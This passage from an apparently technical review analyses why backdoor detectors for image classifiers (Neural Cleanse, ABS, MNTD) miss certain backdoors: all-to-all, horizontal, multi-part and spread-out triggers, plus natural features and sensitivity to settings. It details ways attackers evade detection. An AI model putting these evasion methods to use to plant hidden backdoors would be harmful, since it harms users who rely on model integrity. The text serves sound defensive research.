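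### All-to-all and source-specific backdoors

An all-to-all backdoor also infects every class, but it evades Neural Cleanse for a different reason. Its single trigger sends images from only one other class to each target class. To build a trigger for class 5 in Gu and colleagues' digit network, Neural Cleanse needs a pattern that makes the network classify almost all images as 5s. The attacker's trigger does this only for images of 4s. So no class need have a small universal trigger, and all ten trigger norms can look like those of a clean model.

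A better outlier test might detect the backdoors when each class has a separate trigger, because the small norms are among the ten measured. But no test on these ten norms is reliable against an all-to-all backdoor, because the search has not measured the weakness that the attacker created.

Xu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on all-to-all attacks and found an AUC of 51.46% on MNIST and 52.34% on CIFAR-10, both about as good as guessing. Only the MNIST result is informative, because Neural Cleanse had reached 92.43% there on all-to-one patches. On CIFAR-10, it had reached only 53.71% on those patches, so it was already close to chance. Trigger size can't explain the drop on MNIST, since the all-to-all trigger there was just four pixels.

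Source-specific backdoors exploit the same weakness. If a trigger only turns 1s into 5s, it helps Neural Cleanse very little, because the pattern it searches for must also turn the other eight digits into 5s, and the backdoor has no effect on those.

The extended version of Neural Cleanse searches each pair of classes separately. This restores the upper bound, because the attacker's trigger works on every image in its own pair. In principle, the extended version should also detect all-to-all backdoors, since only ten of the 90 pairs in a ten-class model would have a planted trigger, too few to shift the median much. Wang and colleagues did not test this, and Xiang and colleagues got false alarms from a similar method, which suggests that it may not work well on images harder than digits.

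Scanning every pair of classes also takes a lot of computation. A model with 43 classes has 1,806 pairs, and YouTube Face has about 1.6 million. At the 14.6 seconds per search that Wang and colleagues measured for single classes, scanning all the YouTube Face pairs would take about 278 days on one graphics card. They suggest a divide-and-conquer algorithm that multiplies the original scanning time by the logarithm of the number of classes instead of the number itself. That would cut the scan to perhaps two days, but they left the detailed evaluation to future work.

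### The horizontal class backdoor

Searching by pairs assumes that the trigger works on every image of a source class. In *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023) break this assumption with a backdoor whose trigger works only on images that also have some innocuous feature, such as a smile or rain. The feature is unrelated to the model's task and occurs in every class, which is why they call the backdoor horizontal.

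One example is a face-recognition model that identifies anyone who wears sunglasses and smiles as an administrator. It labels people correctly if they only smile or only wear sunglasses. In an experiment, an object detector failed to report a person who wore a blue T-shirt (the trigger) in the rain (the feature). Shirts with the same print in other colours had no such effect.

Suppose the attacker's trigger works only on smiling faces, and 40% of the people in a set of photographs are smiling. The trigger then works on about 40% of the images in each class, far below the 99% that Neural Cleanse requires. The search has to find a pattern that also works on unsmiling faces, and the backdoor doesn't make such a pattern easier to find. Splitting the images by class doesn't help, because each class contains both smiling and unsmiling faces. The defender could run the search on smiling faces alone,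 but would first have to guess that smiling matters.

Ma and colleagues tested the horizontal backdoor on handwritten digits, traffic signs, faces and medical images. They used a simple trigger, a small white square in a fixed position, so that any failure to detect the backdoor would be due to its type, not to an unusual trigger. They report that the attack evaded all eleven defences they tried, including Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD.

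Missing the horizontal backdoor is a more serious failure for MNTD than for Neural Cleanse and ABS, because the attack lies outside the stated scope of those two, while MNTD is supposed to work without assumptions about the attack. Six of the seven people who worked on the earlier tests by Qiu and colleagues also worked on this study, so it does not independently confirm those tests.

These triggers evade detection but give the attacker less control. The sunglasses work only if the wearer also smiles, and the attacker cannot control when it rains. For many attacks this may matter little, because the attacker often chooses the input or can wait for the right conditions.

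### Natural triggers

The failures so far all come from the attacker's choice of backdoor, but even a small patch with a single target class can escape detection if the search finds a different pattern. If the target class is "airplane", both the planted trigger and a picture of a wing may push an image into it. Depending on its random starting point, the search can get stuck on the wing even though the planted trigger is smaller.

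Liu and colleagues showed this on a VGG19 network for CIFAR-10 whose trigger was a yellow rectangle and whose target class was "airplane". Neural Cleanse reconstructed something close to the rectangle from 60% of the random starts. The other 40% produced a pattern that looked like a wing and wasn't clearly smaller than the patterns for other classes. A second scan of the same model could therefore give a different verdict.

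Repeating the search from different starting points should help. If each search has a 40% chance of missing the trigger, independently of the others, five searches will all miss it about 1% of the time. But the defender has to run all five for every class and keep the smallest result for each, which takes five times as much computation. Keeping the smallest result may also lower the norms of some ordinary classes, which could narrow the gap between them and the target class.

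Clean models can also have small triggers. Most of the deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, and some networks rely heavily on them. When Liu and colleagues scanned clean models with their own detector, they found antler-like patterns that made a network classify up to 80% of the test images as deer. They limited the patterns to 6% of the image, about the size of their planted triggers. Only two of their 20 clean VGG19 models reached 80%, and most stayed below 65%.

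(Neural Cleanse would have to make the antlers work on 99% of the images, so its version would probably be larger.)

Besides causing false alarms in clean models, natural triggers can hide a planted one. Several of them may lower the norms for the clean classes or spread them out, so that the planted trigger is no longer an outlier. The premise then fails because of what the network learnt from clean data, even if the attacker's trigger is small.

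### Deep networks

Qiu and colleagues suspected that this problem gets worse in deeper networks. They tested four architectures, each with 33 to 43 million weights and far deeper than most of the networks in the original experiments. They trained one clean model and one backdoored model for each combination of architecture and data set, for a total of 16 models. The backdoors worked on more than 99% of triggered images, and clean accuracy never fell by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

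| Network | Layers | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, backdoored | GTSRB, clean | GTSRB, backdoored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG19 | 19 | passed | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| ResNet101 | 101 | passed | passed | flagged | flagged |
| Inceptionv4 | 150 | passed | passed | passed | passed |
| ResNeXt152 | 152 | passed | passed | passed | passed |

Neural Cleanse flagged three of the eight backdoored models and two of the eight clean ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two groups. It judged both the backdoored and the clean model correctly only for VGG19 on CIFAR-10. The trigger covered about 3.5% of the image, and this one success is consistent with the result of Liu and colleagues, who found perfect detection on the same architecture and data set for triggers covering up to 4%.

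In deeper networks, the reconstructed triggers looked less like the planted patch and more like objects of the target class. Qiu and colleagues suggest that complex networks extract more abstract features, which makes the trigger harder to reconstruct. The wing that Liu and colleagues found was similar, but here the effect appeared in multiple networks.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that Neural Cleanse always classifies deeper backdoored networks as benign. In their own data, however, it flagged the backdoored ResNet101 on traffic signs. It also flagged the clean version, so the flag did not distinguish the two.

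The results of Liu and colleagues also make it doubtful that depth alone is the cause. With the full CIFAR-10 training set, Neural Cleanse detected 73% of the pixel-based backdoors in ResNet110, which has 110 layers, and 60% of those in VGG19. Most of these triggers were larger than those of Qiu and colleagues, however. The number of weights alone doesn't seem to explain the results either. ResNet110 has only about 1.7 million, compared with 42.5 million for ResNet101, but VGG19 has 39 million and was the only architecture for which Neural Cleanse worked in the tests by Qiu and colleagues. The cause could be the combination of depth and size, or something else about these models.

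With one backdoored model per setting, chance is hard to rule out. If Neural Cleanse detected two-thirds of such backdoors whatever the architecture, it would catch three or fewer out of eight about 9% of the time. Its verdict can also vary with the random starting point of its search.

The settings of the search are another possible cause. The developers of Neural Cleanse warn users of their code that a wrong configuration can lead to poor detection. Liu and colleagues measured how much the settings can matter, giving Neural Cleanse just one image per class:

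- On VGG19, a change to the parameter that controls the weight of the mask's size raised the detection rate for pixel-based triggers from 27% to 60%. The share of clean models that passed fell from 100% to 72%.
- On a ResNet, a tenfold increase in the step size of the search raised the detection rate from 7% to 40% for pixel-based triggers and from 17% to 67% for photo filters. The share of clean models that passed fell from 85% to 70%.

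Better settings might therefore have detected more of the deep backdoored networks, though probably with more false alarms. A defender with a single downloaded model can't tell which settings are right for it, because tuning them requires other models already known to be clean or backdoored.

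## ABS and backdoors that spread over many neurons

Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern of pixels without using the network's internal activations, so it can return a wing or an antler instead of the trigger. ABS first changes the activation of one neuron at a time, looking for one that can push images of every class into the same class. It then searches for a trigger that activates this neuron. ABS therefore depends much less on the size of the trigger, but it works only if a single neuron is enough to produce the backdoor's effect.

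### Stimulating one neuron at a time

A neuron's activation is the number it passes to the next layer. ABS runs the model on a clean image and records every activation. It then picks one neuron and tries a range of values for its activation, while holding the other neurons in the same layer at their recorded values. For each value, it runs the remaining layers and records the score of every class, the highest of which determines the model's prediction. These scores give the neuron stimulation function Zᵢ(x), the score of class i when the neuron's activation is x.

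In most image networks these functions consist of straight segments, so ABS could in principle compute them exactly. But the number of segments can grow as fast as Nᵏ for k layers of N neurons, and an exact version by Liu and colleagues took hours to scan a ResNet. ABS therefore samples each function, starting at the recorded activation and moving in both directions. It adds samples wherever three neighbouring points don't lie on a line, and stops once all the functions have become straight.

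The elevation of a class is the highest point of its function minus its original score. ABS computes the elevation for every available image that doesn't belong to the class and keeps the smallest value. For each neuron, it then subtracts the second-largest class elevation from the largest. The ten neurons with the biggest differences become candidates.

Here is a made-up example with three neurons and three images:

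| Neuron | Elevation of class 0 on each image | Elevation of class 7 on each image | Smallest for class 0 | Smallest for class 7 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12, 11, 10 | 1, 2, 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 15, 14, 13 | 12, 12, 11 | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 20, 18, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Neuron A ranks first, although B and C reach higher elevations. B raises two classes almost equally, so it probably represents a feature they share. C works on only two of the images, but a backdoor should work on all of them.

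Liu and colleagues had a geometric reason to think that one image per class would be enough. The score of the target class can be plotted as a surface above a plane whose axes are the activations of two neurons, α and β. In a clean model, the surface is a hill, high only where both activations are in the right range. In their example of a backdoored model, the score is high whenever α is near 70, whatever the value of β, so the surface has a ridge that runs across the whole plane. Changing α alone must eventually cross this ridge, whichever image ABS starts from. For an image that starts with α at 20, the score of the target class rises from 0.1 to 1.2 when α reaches 70.

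### From a candidate to a verdict

A clean model can have candidates too, because stimulation can set a neuron to a value that no image would produce. In an MNIST model, Liu and colleagues found an ordinary neuron and a compromised one with similar stimulation functions. Over all their inputs, including triggered ones, the ordinary neuron's activation never went above 1.8, too low to raise the output for any class, while the compromised neuron's reached 10.4.

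ABS therefore tries to build a trigger for each candidate. As in Neural Cleanse, the trigger has a mask and a pattern, but the quantity to minimise is different:

w₁ · (change in the layer's other neurons) − w₂ · (activation of the candidate) + w₃ · (size of the mask) − w₄ · (similarity to the original image)

The weights w₁ to w₄ set how much each term matters, and ABS adds a large penalty if the mask exceeds a size limit. The first two terms imitate the stimulation step, in which one neuron's activation changed while the others stayed fixed. This is rarely possible with ordinary neurons, since the same part of an image usually affects many of them at once. For photo filters, ABS replaces the mask and pattern with a simple transformation that takes as input each pixel and the largest, smallest and average values around it.

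ABS builds each trigger from 30% of the images and tests it on the rest. The share of test images that the trigger pushes into the suspected target class is the REASR, the attack success rate of the reconstructed trigger. In the original paper, ABS compares a candidate's REASR with those of 100 randomly chosen neurons in the same model and flags the model if the candidate is an outlier. According to Qiu and colleagues, the released code instead uses a fixed threshold of 88%. *BELT* (2023), a study of backdoors that evade detectors, describes the same threshold and the same limit of ten candidates.

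### The original results

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, giving it one image per class. They trained 170 of the backdoored models using nine triggers: five patches, two faint perturbations and two photo filters. For the patches and filters on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, they trained one model at each of three poisoning rates (1%, 9% and 50%). The other seven backdoored models came from earlier studies, including one by Gu and colleagues.

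| Data set and network | Highest REASR of a clean model | REASR of the backdoored models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 80% | 90–100% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 80% | 90–100% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 and ResNet110 | 60% | 90–100% |
| GTSRB, NiN, VGG19 and ResNet110 | 33–65% | 93–100% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 20% | 90–100% |
| Faces, VGG16 | 10% | 100% |
| Ages, 5 layers of neurons | 38% | 100% |
| US traffic signs, Fast R-CNN | 5% | 77–98% |

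(NiN, short for "network in network", is a small ten-layer network. The table leaves out one backdoored GTSRB model with a REASR of 100% and no clean counterpart.)

In every row, the backdoored models score higher than the clean ones. But the lowest backdoored score, 77%, is below the highest clean score, 80%, so no fixed threshold separates the two groups across all tasks. At a threshold of 88%, ABS would raise no false alarms here but would miss the traffic-sign model with a REASR of 77%.

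These figures are raw REASR, which isn't quite a detection rate. Liu and colleagues report it because the final verdicts depend on further settings. When they compare ABS with Neural Cleanse, the "detection rate" they give for ABS is also an average REASR. An average of 98% means that the reconstructed triggers worked on 98% of the test images. It doesn't measure how many models ABS would have flagged.

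Liu and colleagues also call ABS "trigger size agnostic", but this holds only if the size limit is high enough. With the usual limit of 6% of the image, REASR was 100% for triggers that covered up to 10% of the image, but only 33% to 58% for triggers that covered 14% to 25%. Raising the limit to 25% brought REASR back to 100% at every size. They don't report the scores of clean models with the higher limit. Those scores might well be higher too, because a larger patch has more room for antlers and other natural features.

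ABS was fairly fast. It scanned VGG19 on CIFAR-10 in 300 seconds and the face model, which has 2,622 classes and millions of neurons, in about five hours.

Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 models from a public repository without knowing whether any had a backdoor. One model that estimates people's ages had a REASR of 88%, while the other 14 age models scored 57% or less. They called the high-scoring model "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty". Among 15 models that classify people as male or female, the highest score was 86%, but the others ranged from 55% to 83%. A high REASR is apparently much less suspicious when there are only two classes, so a defender would need to know what clean models for the same task usually score.

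### When no single neuron is enough

Suppose the target class's score must rise by 5 before the model changes its prediction, and the trigger raises it by 8, so the backdoor works. ABS's ability to find the backdoor depends on how many neurons produce the rise.

If one neuron produces all of it, ABS can set that neuron to its triggered activation. The score rises by 8, and the prediction flips. If 100 neurons contribute 0.08 each, setting one of them to its triggered activation raises the score by 0.08, which leaves it 4.92 short. To gain the full 5 points through this neuron, ABS would have to raise its activation by 5 / 0.08 = 62.5 times as much as the trigger does. (This assumes that the effect is proportional to the activation, which is only roughly true of a real network.)

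The stimulation step might still allow that, since it can try any value, but the reconstruction step almost certainly couldn't find an image that produces it. The reconstruction step's first term also penalises changes in the layer's other neurons. The real trigger changes 99 of them, so this penalty would push the search away from the trigger's pattern.

A strong backdoor can spread over many neurons and still leave ABS several that each flip the prediction alone. If n neurons contribute equally to a total rise of R in the target class's score, and the prediction flips at a rise of T, each neuron is enough by itself as long as R/n is at least T. In the NiN models for CIFAR-10, triggers that Liu and colleagues reconstructed from compromised neurons raised the highest class score from about 10 to 113 on average. With a rise of 100 and a threshold of 5, up to 20 equal neurons could each flip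 the prediction.

This fits what they found inside their models, where an average of two to eight of the ten candidate neurons were compromised, depending on the network and data set. Any one of the compromised neurons led to a working trigger. The true numbers could be larger, because ABS looked at only ten candidates. So ABS can handle a backdoor that uses several neurons if at least one of them is enough on its own.

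The ridge argument doesn't establish this. If a trigger works on every image, the target class must extend across the whole space of activations, but the ridge could run diagonally. With 100 neurons involved, its position might depend on the sum of their activations. Changing one neuron's activation would still reach the ridge eventually, but perhaps only at a value that no image can produce.

### Two tests with low scores

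Qiu and colleagues tested their rebuilt version of ABS on VGG16 and ResNet18, each trained on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. They used models poisoned at rates of 50%, 11% and 1.5%, and clean models for comparison. All the backdoors had attack success rates above 99%.

Only the models with 50% poisoning had scores like those in the original paper. At 11% and 1.5% poisoning, REASR was below the 88% threshold and close to that of the clean models, so lowering the threshold would not have helped. Scores were also lower for ResNet18 than for VGG16, and lower for traffic signs than for CIFAR-10.

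On CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of 11% means about 5,500 poisoned images, whereas Chen and colleagues needed only 57 for their sunglasses trigger. Attackers normally have reason to use fewer poisoned images, so if this result holds generally, ABS misses most realistic attacks.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that heavy poisoning changes a few neurons drastically, while lighter poisoning changes each neuron less and spreads the backdoor through the network. This is plausible, but they offer it as a possible reason and did not measure how many neurons were involved.

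In the other test, they kept every weight of the backdoored model within 0.01 of the same weight in a clean model. They used a poisoning rate of 50%, at which ABS had worked before, so that if ABS failed, the constraint would be the only obvious reason.

| Data set | Network | Attack success rate | REASR, clean model | REASR, backdoored model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 99.84% | 0.21 | 0.22 |
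| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 99.82% | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| GTSRB | ResNet18 | 99.78% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| GTSRB | VGG16 | 99.91% | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The two VGG16 models scored slightly lower with a backdoor than without one, so REASR carried practically no information about the backdoor.

The constraint doesn't necessarily spread the backdoor over many neurons, although Qiu and colleagues conclude that it does. It limits the change in each weight to 0.01, but small changes across a neuron's many weights can add up. In a VGG16 layer with 512 input channels and 3-by-3 filters, each neuron sums 4,608 weighted inputs. If every input were 1 and every weight moved by 0.01 in the same direction, the sum would change by about 46. Training is unlikely to produce such a coordinated shift, but the constraint doesn't rule out a few strongly affected neurons.

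### Why the results conflict

The original experiments included 98 models with a poisoning rate of 9% or less, covering seven triggers, seven combinations of network and data set, and two of the three poisoning rates. Qiu and colleagues had eight models at 11% or less. Yet for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, Liu and colleagues report no REASR below 90%.

Qiu and colleagues suspect that the reporting partly explains the result. The original paper gives a single score for each group of three models with the same trigger and different poisoning rates, which they point out could be the best model's score. Other parts of that paper make this unlikely. Liu and colleagues plotted the scores of individual models and found that the backdoored and clean ones separated well. They also examined 15 NiN models individually, using five patches with three training settings each, and report very high REASR for the reconstructed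 triggers. The attacks were no weaker at low poisoning rates, since the average success rate over the three models in these groups was at least 98.7%.

The ABS software may have contributed to Qiu and colleagues' results. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, could run ABS on only one of their nine attacks because the release was an executable for CIFAR-10 and one specific network. Qiu and colleagues presumably had to adapt it to test other networks and traffic signs. ABS can also be very sensitive to its settings. In the original experiments, raising the weight w₄ from 10 to 100 cut the average REASR from 98% to 25%, although large changes to w₂ and w₃ made no difference. But Qiu and colleagues' version worked at 50% poisoning, so a broken adaptation can't fully explain their results.

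*A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) used its own implementation of ABS to detect TrojanNN backdoors on CIFAR-10 with close to 100% accuracy. TrojanNN, the attack behind the Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark models, is close to an ideal case for ABS because its triggers target chosen neurons. The result shows that the algorithm can be reproduced, but it is little evidence of how well ABS detects backdoors from ordinary poisoning.

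*Sneaky Spikes* (2023) adapted ABS to spiking networks, a very different type of network whose neurons communicate in pulses. ABS wrongly flagged a clean model, and when it flagged a backdoored one, it identified the wrong target class. The trigger could change position, which may have put the attack outside the scope of ABS.

The networks in the two main studies also differ. ResNet32 and ResNet110, as Liu and colleagues used them, have 0.5 and 1.7 million weights. ResNet18 normally has about 11 million and far more neurons per layer, so a compromised neuron must outrank more neurons to be among the ten candidates. But this can't explain the low scores for VGG16, because ABS didn't score low on VGG19, which is similar but deeper.

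Training choices may be just as important. Veldanda and Garg examined fine-pruning, a defence that removes neurons with little activity on clean inputs in the hope of removing the backdoor too. It had worked on a face-recognition model with a sunglasses trigger. When they trained the same backdoor with other hyperparameters, such as a different learning rate or batch size, clean inputs also activated the backdoor neurons in some of the resulting models, and the defence failed. Neither study of ABS varied the training enough to measure how much these choices affect REASR.

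### A spread-out backdoor or a failed search

A low REASR has several possible causes, each needing a different remedy. There may be no single neuron that can flip the prediction, in which case ABS's premise is false for that model. Such a neuron may exist but rank too low to be among the ten candidates. Or it may be one of the ten, but the optimisation fails to build a trigger that activates it.

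An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that the way ABS ranks candidate neurons can matter. They trained models to resist ABS by penalising either large differences in activation within a layer or large differences in activation between clean and triggered inputs. Either penalty should force the backdoor to spread over several neurons. ABS still detected all the models, but it had to build triggers for the 40 top-ranked candidates instead of ten. Each model therefore still had at least one neuron that was enough to expose the backdoor, even though the training had discouraged this. Liu and colleagues stopped increasing the penalties once clean accuracy had fallen by more than three percentage points, so stronger penalties may have spread the backdoors further.

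Qiu and colleagues do not report a test with 40 candidates. They also knew the real triggers, so they could have stamped one on an image, recorded every neuron's activation, and then set the neurons to those values one at a time while running the model on the clean image. If no neuron flipped the prediction, the single-neuron assumption would be false for that model; otherwise, ABS's search had missed a neuron that could. Without such a test, their results show that ABS failed but not that the backdoors were spread over many neurons, and their conclusion that the single-neuron assumption "is rarely held in practice" goes beyond the evidence.

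### How concentrated backdoors are

Someone who knows the trigger can measure how strongly each neuron responds to it. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for 512 neurons in models with different backdoors, using TAC, the average change in a neuron's output when the trigger is added to a clean image. A "neuron" here is a whole channel of a convolutional layer, so its output is a grid of numbers. TAC values were substantially higher in the backdoored models than in a clean one, and some neurons stood out clearly from the rest.

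*UNIT* (2024) reports something similar for 11 attacks. It used an attribution method, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to a prediction, to select the 1% of neurons in one layer that were most important when the model processed triggered images. It then compared these neurons' activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images. In the backdoored models the activations were much higher on the triggered images, while in a clean model the two sets of activations were indistinguishable. Because *UNIT* chose the 1% cutoff and selected the neurons for their importance on triggered images, the result doesn't show how much of the backdoor lies in the other 99%.

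Pruning gives more direct evidence because it shows what happens to the backdoor when neurons are removed. Xu, Liu and colleagues applied four pruning methods to ResNet18 models for CIFAR-10, with a default poisoning rate of 5%. One of them, ANP, finds suspicious neurons by disturbing their weights in the way most likely to activate a backdoor. The table compares ANP with fine-pruning.

| Attack | Attack success rate before pruning | After ANP | After fine-pruning |
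| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets (fixed patch) | 100% | 1.06% | 71.71% |
| Blend (faint picture over the image) | 100% | 0.33% | 99.99% |
| DFBA (one neuron per layer) | 100% | 9.55% | 0.03% |
| Adap-blend (made to look normal inside the network) | 99.67% | 67.73% | 95.50% |
| Grond (made to avoid prominent neurons) | 98.04% | 94.01% | 99.73% |

ANP removed the BadNets backdoor almost completely, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.13% to 91.60%. It reduced the attack success rate to below 10% for eight of the 12 existing attacks that Xu, Liu and colleagues tested. These backdoors must have depended on neurons that the model mostly didn't need for clean images.

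This result bears on the dispute over ABS because the BadNets model has the same architecture and data set as one of the models on which ABS failed, and its poisoning rate of 5% lies between the 1.5% and 11% that Qiu and colleagues used. If lighter poisoning scattered the backdoor evenly through the network, ANP should have had much more trouble removing it. The result suggests that the REASR was low at least partly because ABS's search failed.

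Pruning results don't settle whether ABS can detect a backdoor, because pruning and stimulation test different things. Pruning shows that the backdoor needs a certain group of neurons, whereas ABS needs a single neuron that can flip the prediction without the others. In the example with 100 neurons, removing 38 would lower the trigger's effect from 8 to 4.96, just below the required 5. The backdoor would stop working, even though no single neuron could have flipped the prediction. A backdoor that relies on a few dozen prominent neurons out of 512 would look concentrated to someone pruning the network, but could still be spread over too many neurons for ABS to detect.

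DFBA and Grond are opposite extremes among the other rows. DFBA's backdoor uses a single neuron in each layer up to the output. Fine-pruning eliminates it, presumably because those neurons are barely active on clean images. Xu, Liu and colleagues designed Grond to spread the backdoor across the network, and even the most effective of the four pruning methods left it with an attack success rate of 85%. They did not run ABS on any of these models, but Grond is good evidence that a backdoor can work without the prominent neurons that ordinary poisoning tends to produce.

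The evidence therefore supports the general idea behind ABS more than its exact premise. Backdoors from ordinary poisoning usually leave a group of neurons that respond unusually strongly to the trigger. Models seem to differ in whether one of these neurons is enough to produce the target label, and in whether ABS ranks it among the first ten.

### Triggers with several parts

Veldanda and Garg tested ABS on a backdoor that responds only when an image contains both a yellow triangle and a red square. The backdoor worked on 99.9% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, but ABS did not detect it. They attribute this to the backdoor needing several neurons to be active at once. If one neuron detects triangles and another detects squares, stimulating either one alone is like showing the network only one of the shapes, which doesn't activate the backdoor.

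That explanation is reasonable, but a neuron in a later layer could still combine the two signals, and Veldanda and Garg don't report looking for one. *FaceHack* (2020), a study of backdoors in face recognition, cites another experiment in which a trigger made of two patterns produced a backdoor that involved more than one neuron.

A trigger with separate parts doesn't necessarily cause this problem. One of the five patches that Liu and colleagues used consisted of several pieces, and its REASR was 100% for all eight combinations of network and data set. This result is evidence against the claim in a review, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), that an attacker can easily bypass ABS by spreading the trigger over the image. The backdoor of Veldanda and Garg probably differs because it requires both shapes, so the network can't rely on either one alone. If the pieces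 of a trigger always appear together in training, the network doesn't have to detect all of them, and a single piece, or a single neuron, may be enough.

This failure lies outside ABS's threat model, because Liu and colleagues excluded combinations of triggers. It is still a useful test of the premise, because the trigger is small, has a fixed form and works on every class.

### The cost of stimulating groups

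The obvious remedy is to stimulate several neurons together, but the number of groups grows quickly with group size. A layer with 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs, about 22 million groups of three and roughly 3 × 10²⁰ groups of ten. If stimulating the single neurons took two minutes, as it did for VGG19 on CIFAR-10, the pairs would take about eight and a half hours and the groups of three about 60 days. These estimates assume that each group takes no longer than a single neuron, but in practice it would take longer because the neurons in a group can have different activations.

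Liu and colleagues tried a less computationally demanding version on the 15 NiN models, rebuilding the triggers using all the compromised neurons that ABS had found instead of just one. The new triggers were no better. This supports their decision to use single neurons for those models, but ABS had found every neuron in the group by stimulating it alone. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the method could detect a backdoor in which no single neuron is enough. They acknowledge that detecting such a backdoor requires working out which neurons interact without trying all the combinations.

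Unlimited computing power wouldn't fully solve this problem. A clean network also recognises a deer by the joint activity of many neurons, so setting enough of them freely can make it predict "deer" for any image, even without a backdoor. Testing larger groups of neurons would therefore help ABS find spread-out backdoors, but it would also make it harder to confirm that a clean model has none.

### Several triggers and chosen source classes

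ABS also assumes one trigger per target class. A survey by Li and colleagues, including one of the designers of ABS, lists this as a limitation, along with the search through single neurons. Li, Ma and colleagues (2021) state in *NTD* that ABS is ineffective when several triggers lead to the same class, but they give no reason beyond this assumption. If each trigger had its own compromised neuron, ABS would need to find only one of these neurons to flag the model, just as Neural Cleanse needs to find only one of several small triggers. ABS seems more likely to miss the backdoor when the triggers share neurons or work only in combination.

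The assumption that the trigger works on images of every class matters more, because ABS relies on it to select candidate neurons. ABS keeps each neuron's smallest elevation over all the images. If a backdoor turns only horses into ships, its neuron may raise the "ship" score strongly on a picture of a horse but hardly at all on a picture of a frog. ABS then keeps the small value from the frog, and the neuron drops out of the ranking. The horizontal class backdoor of Ma and colleagues could cause the same problem within a class, if the image that ABS receives lacks the required feature.

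Liu and colleagues tested ABS on source-specific attacks, although it was not designed for them. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with ten triggers, each of which made the model classify images of one class as the next, and gave ABS five additional images per class. The average attack success rate was 93.7%. ABS reconstructed triggers with a REASR of 100% for nine of the ten target classes and 17% for the tenth, "ship".

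However, the clean comparison model had a REASR of 100% for "deer", and the reconstructed trigger again looked like antlers. ABS could find most of the source-specific backdoors, but a REASR of 100% no longer showed that a model had one. Xiang and colleagues had the same trouble with natural features when they searched pairs of classes.

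## How MNTD learns to recognise backdoored models

MNTD trains a classifier, called the meta-classifier, to recognise backdoored neural networks, instead of reconstructing a trigger and applying a rule to it as Neural Cleanse and ABS do. The defender trains thousands of small models as examples for the meta-classifier, which classifies each model by its outputs on ten test inputs.

### Training the shadow models

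Xu and colleagues call these networks, which they train themselves, shadow models. They train all the clean ones on the same small data set, starting from different random weights. For each backdoored one, they draw an attack at random, poison the data with it and train a network on the result, a procedure they call jumbo learning.

An attack consists of a mask m, a pattern t, a transparency α, a target class yₜ and a proportion p of the data to poison. The first three turn an image x into a triggered image x′:

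x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α) · t + α · x)

and the label of x′ becomes yₜ. The mask is 1 at every pixel that the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere. Here α is the weight of the original image, the reverse of its meaning in Chen and colleagues' formula. If α is 0.9, a covered pixel with an original value of 0.2 and a trigger value of 0.9 becomes 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27.

For images, the defender samples from these ranges:

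- The mask is a square of between 2×2 and 5×5 pixels at a random position (80% of the time) or the whole image (20%).
- Each pixel of the pattern gets a random value between 0 and 1.
- For whole-image triggers, α lies between 0.8 and 0.95. For patches, it is 0 a quarter of the time and otherwise between 0.5 and 0.8.
- The target class can be any class, with equal probability.
- The proportion p lies between 5% and 50%.

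About 20% of the backdoored shadow models have a faint trigger over the whole image, 20% have an opaque patch and 60% have a partly transparent patch. Xu and colleagues poison copies of clean images and add them to the clean data without removing the originals. If the number of poisoned copies is 50% of the number of clean images (p = 50%), a third of the combined set is poisoned.

The full training set for the meta-classifier has 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored shadow models. Each of them learns from only 2% of the original training data, which is 1,000 images for CIFAR-10. The attacker in these experiments has a separate 50%, or 25,000 images. (Xu and colleagues describe the defender's set as 2% of the size of the attacker's, but by these figures it is 4%.)

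Because they are trained on so little data, the shadow models are less accurate than the attacker's models. On CIFAR-10, the clean shadow models label 39% of test images correctly, compared with 61% for the attacker's clean models. On MNIST, the figures are 95% and 98%. The lower accuracy is acceptable if a backdoor affects an inaccurate network's outputs in much the same way as an accurate one's. Xu and colleagues do not report how often the triggers worked in the shadow models.

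### Ten queries and one score

The meta-classifier requires a description of each model in a fixed format. Xu and colleagues feed the same ten inputs, called queries, to every model and join each model's outputs into one vector. A ten-class model outputs ten numbers per query, so its vector has 100 numbers. The meta-classifier, a small two-layer network, turns this vector into a single score, which should be higher for backdoored models.

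Ten arbitrary images might reveal very little, because a backdoor hardly shows on most inputs. Xu and colleagues start with random noise and then adjust the queries and the meta-classifier's weights together:

1. They feed the current queries to the shadow models and collect the output vectors.
2. The meta-classifier scores each vector, and a loss function (binary cross-entropy) measures how far the scores are from the correct labels, clean or backdoored.
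3. They calculate how a small change to each weight of the meta-classifier would affect the loss. They also trace the effect back through the shadow models to every pixel of every query.
4. They adjust the weights and the pixels to lower the loss, then repeat.

The shadow models' weights stay fixed during this process. Step 3 requires access to those weights, which the defender has from training the shadow models. Inspecting someone else's model requires only the ten finished queries.

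Without this tuning, the AUC dropped by as much as 30%. The tuned queries for MNIST contain small local patterns and don't look like digits. Xu and colleagues tentatively attribute these patterns to the many small patches among the training triggers.

According to Qiu and colleagues, the released code reads the outputs as logits, the raw class scores a network computes before converting them into probabilities. An online service may return only the probabilities. The logarithm of each probability equals its logit minus a number shared by all classes in that query, so the defender could recover the differences between the logits but not their overall level.

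### What the preparation costs

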